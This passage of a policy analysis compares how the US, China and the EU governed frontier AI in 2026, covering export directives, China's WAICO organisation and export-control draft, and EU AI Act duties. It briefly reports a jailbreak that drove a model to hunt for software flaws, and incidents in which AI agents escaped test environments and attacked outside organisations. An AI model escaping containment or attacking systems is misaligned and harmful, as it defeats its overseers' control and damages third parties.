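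Trump had backed away from a draft in May, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns about regulation. The draft gave the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Thirty days is about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and 90 days would have been about two fifths. The United States loses hardly any of that lead, however, because a developer can go on training its next model during the review, even though it loses some revenue.

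So the order is close to the prediction that Washington would restrict its own developers only with their consent. The risks the government tests for also match what was predicted. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These are all misuse risks, so a model that deceived its own developers could still pass these tests.

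On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers, The Decoder reported. OpenAI may think testing is inexpensive, or it may expect a mandatory rule to hurt smaller competitors more than itself. Either way, its position is evidence against the view that the administration avoids binding rules simply because the industry asks it to.

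### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to restrict access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably separate foreign nationals from other users at such short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

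Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 look for flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

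The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had made sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Researchers use "alignment" in a different sense, and even a model that is well aligned in their sense can be dangerous if a hostile user gets access to it.

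The table codes the federal measures by the five features of a commitment's content.

| | What it restricts | Who bears the restriction | How binding | Who oversees it | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Action Plan** | Transfers of chips | Foreign buyers, chip sellers | Strategy without legal force | Federal agencies | Misuse, use by rivals, poorly understood models |
| **AI Opportunity statement** | Nothing | Nobody | Declaration | Nobody | None |
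| **San Francisco Declaration** | Transfers of technology and know-how | Foreign buyers | Declaration | Working groups of signatories | Theft, coercion, disruption |
| **Remote-access rule** | Chips used to serve Chinese companies | Chinese developers, data centres, chip sellers | Law with penalties | Commerce Department | Use by rivals |
| **June executive order** | Nothing by law; asks for early access | US developers, by consent | Voluntary | Security agencies and the Commerce Department | Cyber misuse, theft |
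| **June directive** | Foreigners' access to two models | Anthropic and all its customers | Binding order | Commerce Department | Misuse, diversion to the wrong users |

None of the six restricts how an American company trains a model, and only the June directive imposed a large cost on an American frontier developer.

Security interests explain much of it. The directive legally limited transfer, and the Commerce Department justified lifting it with a new assessment of "diversion risk", the chance that technology ends up with the wrong user. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". A leading country that fears losing its best technology might well accept a few weeks of lost sales to protect it.

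The directive's scope is harder to explain, because it shut out British and Japanese users along with Chinese ones. A measure aimed at rivals would have exempted allies. Helberg said the administration had managed the release of advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not come under attack. He may be sincere, but the directive also stopped those partners from using the models to find their own weaknesses, and more than 100 security researchers objected for a similar reason.

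Politics is a serious alternative explanation for the directive. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) recalled that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. Trump had called the company "woke" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, a security rule applied evenly would have covered it as well. But a government that only wanted to punish Anthropic had little reason to relent after 18 days. The evidence behind the directive is still secret, so nobody outside the government can say how far it was motivated by security and how far by the quarrel. The directive shouldn't count as strong evidence for or against the interest explanation.

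This makes the review seem less voluntary, because a developer that declines to share its next model now knows that the Commerce Department can withdraw the model from the market in an afternoon.

### The administration's case

The administration's argument starts with the companies that built the technology. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the Pax Silica summit in June that "governments didn't build the frontier of technology here. Our companies did." On this view, a rule that slows American developers by three months gives China three more months to catch up. If China then took the lead, its government would have the most say over how the most powerful systems behave.

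McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against international AI treaties in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. Neither speaks for the administration, but their reasoning is close to its own. Inspectors could check nuclear treaties because the goal was clear and the components were scarce. Checking an AI treaty would require deep access to models, data and code, which governments are very unlikely to grant rivals. Countries also cheat when they think their security is at stake. A treaty would therefore restrain the honest side while the other side caught up.

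The restriction on Anthropic is the best evidence for the administration's position. The Commerce Department could take a model away from users worldwide within hours because its developer was American. It could not have done that to a Chinese company, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. As long as American developers lead, new hacking abilities will usually appear first where the US government can see them and warn the people who need to prepare. Any cap that let China catch up would reduce this advantage.

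This is a good argument against an agreement that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against domestic rules, which need no foreign inspectors. A mandatory 30-day test would barely reduce the lead. Some of the facts have also changed since January 2025, when McBride and Thierer cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. By June 2026 the government was testing models for biological and chemical risks and had pulled one from the market over hacking.

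The argument also largely leaves out misalignment. A lead protects Americans from a rival's models, but not from a model that escapes its American developer's control. A lead reduces that danger only if the leader is willing to give up part of it, for instance by delaying a model for several months while researchers find out why it misbehaves. None of the six measures sets a level of danger at which an American developer would have to do so.

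## China: seeking access and a larger say

A limit on AI can help the country in second place or keep it there, depending on the terms. Suppose the United States has 72 units of computing power and China has 10, in line with Epoch AI's estimates of their shares. If a treaty made both countries switch off half their chips, they would have 36 and 5, and the American advantage would still be about seven to one. A treaty that capped every country at 10 units would take 62 from the United States and none from China.

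A close follower should therefore accept a common ceiling more readily than a proportional cut. It should object most to limits on transfers, such as chip controls, because they slow the follower and leave the leader free to continue.

Open technology also suits a follower. Its developers can study what others publish, and they can attract users by giving away models that few people would pay for when better ones are on sale. Quartz noted that American models are generally behind paywalls, while many Chinese models are cheap or free and anyone can download them. A follower also benefits from organisations in which every state has an equal voice, because most states are even further behind and share its complaints about exclusion.

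But China is ahead in AI of nearly every country except the United States. If the interest explanation is right, China is likely to start restricting transfers once it has technology worth protecting, even while it condemns American restrictions.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2026 white paper

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative gives development and security equal weight, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and calls for AI to always remain under human control. China submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology two years later (China, 2025), so it was evidently still official policy.

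Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The full text, in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". In economics, nobody can be excluded from using a public good, which isn't true of a paid model or a chip under export control. The plan's six principles are benefit to people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness, and open cooperation.

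The white paper of 17 June 2026 covers global governance in general, including trade wars and support for developing economies. At its launch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited every country to join a new AI organisation. Zhao Haibing, a senior economic official, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development". The timing helped them, because five days earlier the US directive had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's new models, and the G7 countries were meeting in France to discuss giving access to American AI only to trusted allies.

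These demands fit the follower's interests well, and they hardly changed over three years in which Chinese models stayed about seven months behind. This only weakly supports the view that interests explain the demands, because a government that sincerely believed in openness and sovereignty would have been just as consistent.

Neither the initiative nor the action plan proposes a shared limit on training, although China would give up less under one than the United States would. One possible reason is that other countries would want to inspect Chinese laboratories. Another is that China, though behind, expects to take the lead and so does not want a limit.

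### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference in 2025, and Wang signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

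The agreement had 29 founding members. Twelve were Asian, ten were African, and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus, Russia and Serbia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos were among the Asian signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later.

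China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first member to do so. Three days later, its foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The original 29 signatories and the eight later ones add up to only 37, possibly because the count of 29 left out China.

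A ratified agreement is a stronger legal form than a declaration, but this one seems to ask little of its members. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, set out three priorities:

- capacity building, which means training, joint research and technical help for countries with little AI of their own
- matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and building open-source software together
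- supporting the UN and its existing goals for digital technology and development

Sun and Zhou also reported that membership would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from the regional communications body RCC, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among its objectives.

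None of these accounts mentions testing frontier models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control, although China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised the problem of control. WAICO's work on technical standards could eventually include safety tests, but neither China nor a member that wants cheap models and training for its engineers has much reason to put those tests first. The agreement looks shallow, as Downs and his co-authors used the term, because it mostly involves China continuing what it was already doing, such as releasing open models and running training programmes for developing countries.

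WAICO only partly fits the prediction that China would favour UN bodies. Chinese officials present it as supporting the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and its members are supposed to work as sovereign equals. But it is a separate organisation that China proposed, hosts and was first to ratify. By moving first, China used one of the methods that Krasner attributed to powerful states. The United States did something similar with Pax Silica, though it chooses its partners, whereas China says any country may join WAICO.

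### Scoring WAICO against other bodies

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure how far WAICO differs from what already exists. The team, based mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, selected 15 laws, declarations and organisations and read a public founding text for each. They scored how much each text emphasises a principle as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

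orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2 to +3. A second scale measures breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. A third, from 0 to 5, gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| | Orientation | Breadth | Institutional machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
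| **WAICO, as proposed** | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **China's 2023 initiative** | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| **UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics** | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| **UN dialogue and scientific panel** | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| **Bletchley summit** | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| **EU AI Act** | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. A joint statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies also scored +2.0, but BRICS limits its membership. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to anchor a second centre of AI governance, and they think it will serve mainly as a place for developing countries to agree on a common position.

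How empty that corner looks depends partly on where one draws its edge. UNESCO's recommendation is open to all states and scores +1.0, so a half-point change on one principle would give it the same score as the 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the cases differently, and they did not formally test whether independent coders would agree.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in safety is that the index adds safety and rights together, so the score can't show whether WAICO neglects frontier risk. An organisation that insisted on strict tests for frontier models but ignored human rights would lose one point, and so would one that did the reverse. WAICO could score +2 even with full marks for safety, if it also had full marks for sovereignty, development and openness and none for rights.

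The scores also date from June 2026, before the agreement existed. WAICO got one point for machinery, but the signed text covers its structure, decision-making and membership, so it would score higher now. Guey and colleagues judged its orientation from founding statements, which tend to be broader than the negotiated legal texts they used for several other bodies.

They predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, set no political condition for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which requires a commitment to democratic values. The first two predictions look right so far. On the third, Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups, but most other known WAICO signatories are not in the Global Partnership.

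### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. The proposed bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), which printed the commerce ministry's answers to reporters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions.

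Under the draft, a Chinese company exports technology if it installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not if the customer uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Foreign businesses could therefore keep paying to use the model without having a copy of it. Most American frontier developers already serve their customers this way.

The controls do not cover technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper. New open-source releases would need a licence, which the ministry says would be automatic and almost immediate. Even so, officials could learn of a release in advance, and tightening an existing licence requirement would probably be easier than introducing one.

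This exemption weakens the draft as a safeguard against misuse. Installing a restricted model for one German manufacturer might require a full licence, but releasing it to everyone, including criminals, would normally get an automatic one. The ban on malicious-code technology might block the most dangerous releases, but the ministry's answers don't explain how it would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write malware. The exemption makes more commercial sense. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and improving capabilities, and free downloads are a large part of their appeal.

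The solar industry is a useful comparison because China dominates it. The same draft covers 12 solar technologies and would ban exports of the means to make one new type of panel. The ministry listed many situations in which AI exporters would get automatic licences, including joint research abroad and work on international standards, but it listed none for solar. China seems to be more generous with technology in a field where it is still trying to win users than in one it already dominates, as the interest explanation would predict.

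The ministry called the revision routine and said it was aimed at no particular country, noting that other major economies also have export controls. It said that the malicious-code tools could harm everyone if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained them, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. It also promised that most AI technology would remain free to export. Washington defends its own controls in much the same way. China's draft is milder in one respect, because it lets foreigners use restricted models online, whereas the June directive shut them out of Anthropic's altogether.

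Fear of misuse may explain part of the list. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. But fear of hacking doesn't explain why the list includes designs for advanced AI chips or factory methods for solar panels. Chinese analysts gave Global Times a simpler explanation, that China used to depend on imported technology and now also exports it.

China has therefore begun to adopt the kind of restriction it criticises, though only in part. In July, officials reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to limit foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China, a research firm, said the government was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks. The October draft added no limits on online access, so competitiveness seems to have outweighed security on that point.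 The interest explanation predicts that the open-source exemption will shrink if Chinese models overtake American ones.

The ministry also said it would ease exports between WAICO members when they share technology, build capacity or write rules together. Joining would then give a country better access to Chinese technology, much as joining an American-led group can give it better access to American chips.

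### Content control and frontier safety at home

At home, China regulates its AI companies more heavily than the US federal government does. It adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. Information control was a central goal of all three, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The first two grew out of the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content, although Carnegie found that academics, journalists, technology companies and mid-level officials shaped the details.

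The 2023 rules require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file's data.

Newer rules go beyond political content. In April 2026 ten government agencies issued measures on ethical review of AI research, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes as part of a system that relies heavily on institutions reviewing themselves. Rules on AI agents and human-like AI followed in July. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* sums up their principle as AI that assists people and does not "harm, deceive or exploit them". These rules have disrupted some services. IAPP, an association of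 privacy professionals, reported that some major platforms suspended their role-play characters until they could review them.

A model can satisfy a content rule and still be dangerous. A chatbot may refuse every question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and then help someone break into a bank. Its answers on politics don't show whether it would deceive its developer or resist being switched off. Labels help people recognise a fake video, but they don't limit what the model that made it can do.

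The main Chinese text on frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. It names loss of control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. The 2023 rules are binding, but they exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without breaking them.

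| | What it restricts | Who bears the restriction | How binding | Who oversees it | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023 initiative and 2025 action plan** | Exclusion and technology controls | Mainly governments ahead of China | Declarations | Nobody; China wants a UN-led system | Unequal access, misuse, loss of control in general terms |
| **WAICO agreement** | Little or nothing | Nobody in particular | Agreement creating a body | Its members | Unequal access; safety in general terms |
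| **Draft export controls** | Transfers of listed technology | Chinese exporters, foreign buyers | Law once final; registration already required | Commerce and science ministries | Misuse, loss of control, threats to national security |
| **Generative AI and labelling rules** | Public services and their output | Companies serving the Chinese public | Binding rules | Chinese regulators | Political instability, deception, harm to users |
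| **Safety framework 2.0** | Nothing by law | Developers, by choice | Guidance | Companies, with official advice | A wide range, including loss of control |

This pattern roughly fits the prediction that China would accept binding rules at home if they didn't slow its developers. The legally binding rules apply mostly to what the public sees, while the advice on frontier risks is voluntary. A competitive motive can't explain the content rules, though, because they cost Chinese companies money and give them no advantage over American ones. The Party's wish to protect its hold on power explains them better, as does the association between safety and stability that Guo and Zhang found in Chinese official texts.

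Beijing wouldn't accept this separation between political control and safety. Its official position is that development and security deserve equal weight, and its idea of security includes social order. On this view, a chatbot that spreads political rumours to millions of people is a safety failure. The regulatory system built on this idea could also be useful for frontier safety. Regulators already assess public-facing models and can hold back a service, so they could add tests for hacking or deception without creating a new agency.

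So far the law doesn't require such tests. The newly added Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision, but it sets no detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. The legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

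## The European Union: regulating models built mostly elsewhere

The EU legally requires the kind of safety testing that China only recommends and the United States only requests. The AI Act applies to any supplier that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency. The EU can impose these rules on a developer in San Francisco because the developer would have to give up its European sales to avoid them.

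Suppose that developer earns €2 billion a year in profit from Europe and would spend €100 million a year to comply with the rules. It will comply, since leaving would cost 20 times as much. But if compliance cost more than €2 billion a year, the developer would leave, and European companies would lose the model they rely on. Dependence on foreign models therefore limits how strict the EU can make its rules.

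The rules affect people outside Europe when a company cannot confine its compliance to Europe. A company can label AI-generated pictures for European users alone, but safety testing is harder to confine because Americans and Indians usually use the same model. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper by the law professor Pierre Larouche for the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the EU hoped to repeat the Brussels effect of its data protection law. So far the Act has inspired some similar national laws but no global standard.

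Foreign companies pay most of the cost of the rules for general-purpose models because Europeans build so few of those models. The rules also help European developers in one respect. Recital 106 of the Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies EU copyright standards to every general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. The stated reason is that nobody should gain a competitive advantage from lower standards. A company that trains its models in Europe already has to follow European copyright law, so the rule costs its foreign competitors more.

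### What developers have to do

The duties depend largely on how much computing power a developer used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the first threshold at 10²³ floating point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A model above this threshold usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the first threshold at about 1.1 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

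The Act's articles are available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. They require the developer of any general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits
- adopt a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training data

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers don't have to do the first two.

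A second threshold, at 10²⁵ operations, is 100 times higher. With the same training data, a model reaches it at about 110 billion parameters. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses systemic risk, meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long in advance, they will often know before training ends. They can argue that their model is an exception, but the Commission can disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

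Developers of these models have four further duties, and open-source developers are not exempt. They must test their models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

The articles contain little detail on how to do any of this. Independent experts set out the details in a code of practice, which they finished in July 2025 after consulting developers, most of them American. Developers that follow its safety chapter decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and bring in outside evaluators in most cases. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed the code in 2025, while Meta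 refused.

Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code also has less legal weight than legislators planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. It notes that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

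### Where alignment comes in

Recital 110 mentions alignment and loss of control, but the article that sets out the four duties doesn't. The risks the recital lists include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. An annex does require developers of systemic-risk models to document how they adapted those models, including through alignment.

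Developers of systemic-risk models have a legal duty to look for systemic risks. The voluntary code is more specific and lists four that signatories must always assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither the law nor the code sets a maximum level of risk. A developer that finds signs of deception in its model decides for itself whether they are acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that decision.

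### Agents that escaped during testing

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* records, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also impose the fine of up to 3 percent of turnover, which would be up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

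The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, more powers over products, such as chatbots, that run on a company's own model. The office can inspect the company's premises and fine it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the company fails to cooperate. At 5 percent, the same company would pay about €2.7 million a day.

The first case began within months. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early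 December but was still assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 97*). But the Act also requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which they can hardly do if everything before release is exempt. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the models that escaped were versions of ones already on sale in Europe.

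If the companies win this argument, the EU will have little control over the models that matter most for alignment. A developer's most capable model is often unreleased, and a law based on market access has the least force over a product that isn't for sale. Such a law is also weak against a developer that gives its model away, since a Chinese company with few European customers would lose little from a European ban.

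The choice of two American companies is weak evidence about whether the EU is protecting its own, because no European developer has reported a similar breach for comparison.

### Four years of changing positions

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. CERRE explains that officials expected each company to build its AI system mostly by itself, so they copied the EU's product safety rules, which cover a large and varied set of firms. Many of the companies affected would have been European makers of medical devices or recruitment software, and the original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It would therefore have been a poor way to shift costs onto American frontier developers.

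ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. European Sources Online dates the Council's negotiating position to 6 December 2022 and the Parliament's to 14 June 2023. In the Council's text, national governments accepted that some duties for high-risk systems would extend to general-purpose AI, with the details to follow. But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

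By then France had Mistral AI, founded that April, and Germany had high hopes for the start-up Aleph Alpha. Both countries therefore had more to lose from limits on models, and both resisted them, as the interest explanation predicts. Italy fits this explanation less well because it had no comparable developer. Lobbying is another possible explanation. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, and a government can adopt a company's position without working out what is good for the country.

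The three governments lost on their main point, since the December 2023 deal kept binding duties, but the deal suited their companies fairly well. The stricter duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had passed at the time. The open-source exemption also helped Mistral, which was giving its models away. A threshold near the frontier also makes sense for safety, so it doesn't prove that the aim was to protect European companies. It would be stronger evidence of that aim if the Commission, which can change the threshold, raised it just far enough to release European developers from the stricter duties.

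Pressure to loosen the Act grew after it became law. In September 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for rolling back parts of it to help European industry. The Digital Omnibus followed, entering into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or as safety components in products such as medical devices.

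| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
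| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The deadline for older models comes from the original timetable, which EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) lists, and the Omnibus left it alone.

The Omnibus mostly eased the parts of the Act that cost European companies money. It delayed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months, extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and moved machinery, a major European industry, largely out of the Act and into its own safety law. It left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. American pressure doesn't explain this pattern well, because the US government would presumably have wanted relief for OpenAI and Google before German machine makers.

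The official explanation for the delays weakens the case that the European Union was acting on its interests. The EU said that technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that many national authorities weren't ready. That was true, and the code for general-purpose models was ready in time. Either explanation would lead to the same list of delays. But if the standards are finished in 2027 and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, the official explanation will no longer account for the delay.

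### Costs that Europe chose to bear

The EU first regulated its own hospitals, banks and manufacturers, and added frontier models later. A government concerned only with its competitive position would have regulated only the foreign frontier models. The EU also chose binding rules when most regulators were issuing ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

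The Act's legal foundations help explain why. Its two treaty bases are the EU's powers to harmonise rules for the single market and to protect personal data, and it draws on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. National governments keep most powers over security, and the Act exempts military AI. So when officials in Brussels see a dangerous technology, they usually treat it as a product to certify. Guo and Zhang found the same tendency in the vocabulary of EU documents. The ideas explanation fits better here than the interest explanation, which doesn't account for the EU's heavy regulation of recruitment software.

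The Act may even strengthen the American companies it is supposed to restrain. CERRE argues that AI firms are already familiar with what an AI law covers, whereas a manufacturer that adds AI to its products has to learn a new set of rules. The Omnibus partly offsets this disadvantage by giving more weight to existing product laws.

| | What it restricts | Who bears the restriction | How binding | Who oversees it | Risks named |
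|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties for all general-purpose models** | Release without documentation and a copyright policy | Mostly foreign developers | Law with penalties | Commission | Poorly understood models, copyright infringement |
| **Duties for systemic-risk models** | Release without testing, risk reduction and security | Mostly US developers | Law with penalties | Commission | A wide range, including misuse and loss of control |
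| **Code of practice** | The same, in more detail | Developers that sign | Voluntary way of meeting the law | Commission | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |
| **High-risk rules** | Particular uses, such as hiring | European and foreign companies | Law with penalties, from December 2027 | Mostly national authorities | Harm to health, safety and rights |

The two rows on general-purpose models match the prediction closely, but the high-risk rules don't. As noted earlier, an EU law that cost European developers more than American ones would count against the interest explanation. The high-risk rules don't quite meet that test, because the Europeans who bear their costs are mostly not frontier developers.

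### Two levers and an alliance

Larouche, writing for CERRE, plots the EU and other governments on a chart whose two axes represent ways of influencing AI companies. A government can control companies directly, mainly through regulation, or it can change how much power they have and how concentrated that power is, for instance through competition law. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's goals, and he thinks the United States has been moving in the same direction since its 2025 action plan. Middle powers face a few powerful foreign companies and have little control over them. The EU faces the same companies but has much more control over them through the AI Act. Its competition law and its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, are meant to spread private power more widely.

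The positions on the chart are Larouche's judgements, since he doesn't measure either axis. His placement of the United States is debatable, because the US government steers exports and investment but lets American developers train whatever models they like.

Larouche advises the EU to ally with middle powers such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore rather than build a digital empire of its own. These countries want similar things from AI and face the same foreign companies. He recommends moderate state control, stronger competition and more open models, so that AI becomes an ordinary input that any business can buy. The alliance also makes sense under the interest explanation, because a bloc with more customers would be harder for a developer to abandon and its members have few frontier developers to protect.

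Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, the Indian IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT gave the project support or input. CERRE states that these organisations bear no responsibility for the paper and that the views are the author's own. Amazon and Microsoft would probably welcome moderate regulation, since both sell AI services and have invested in frontier developers. They would be less pleased with the advice to enforce competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which applies to both, so the paper isn't simply an industry brief.

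The advice has a drawback for alignment that the paper only touches on. Larouche acknowledges that regulators find it harder to see what is happening when power is spread among many companies. The AI Office can question five frontier developers about how they test for loss of control, but it would struggle to question 500, especially if many were running modified copies of open models.

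## The United Kingdom: testing models and keeping US ties

Some frontier developers give a UK government institute access to their models before release, though the UK, unlike the EU, can't fine a developer that refuses to answer its questions. The country also has strong AI research, including at Google DeepMind in London.

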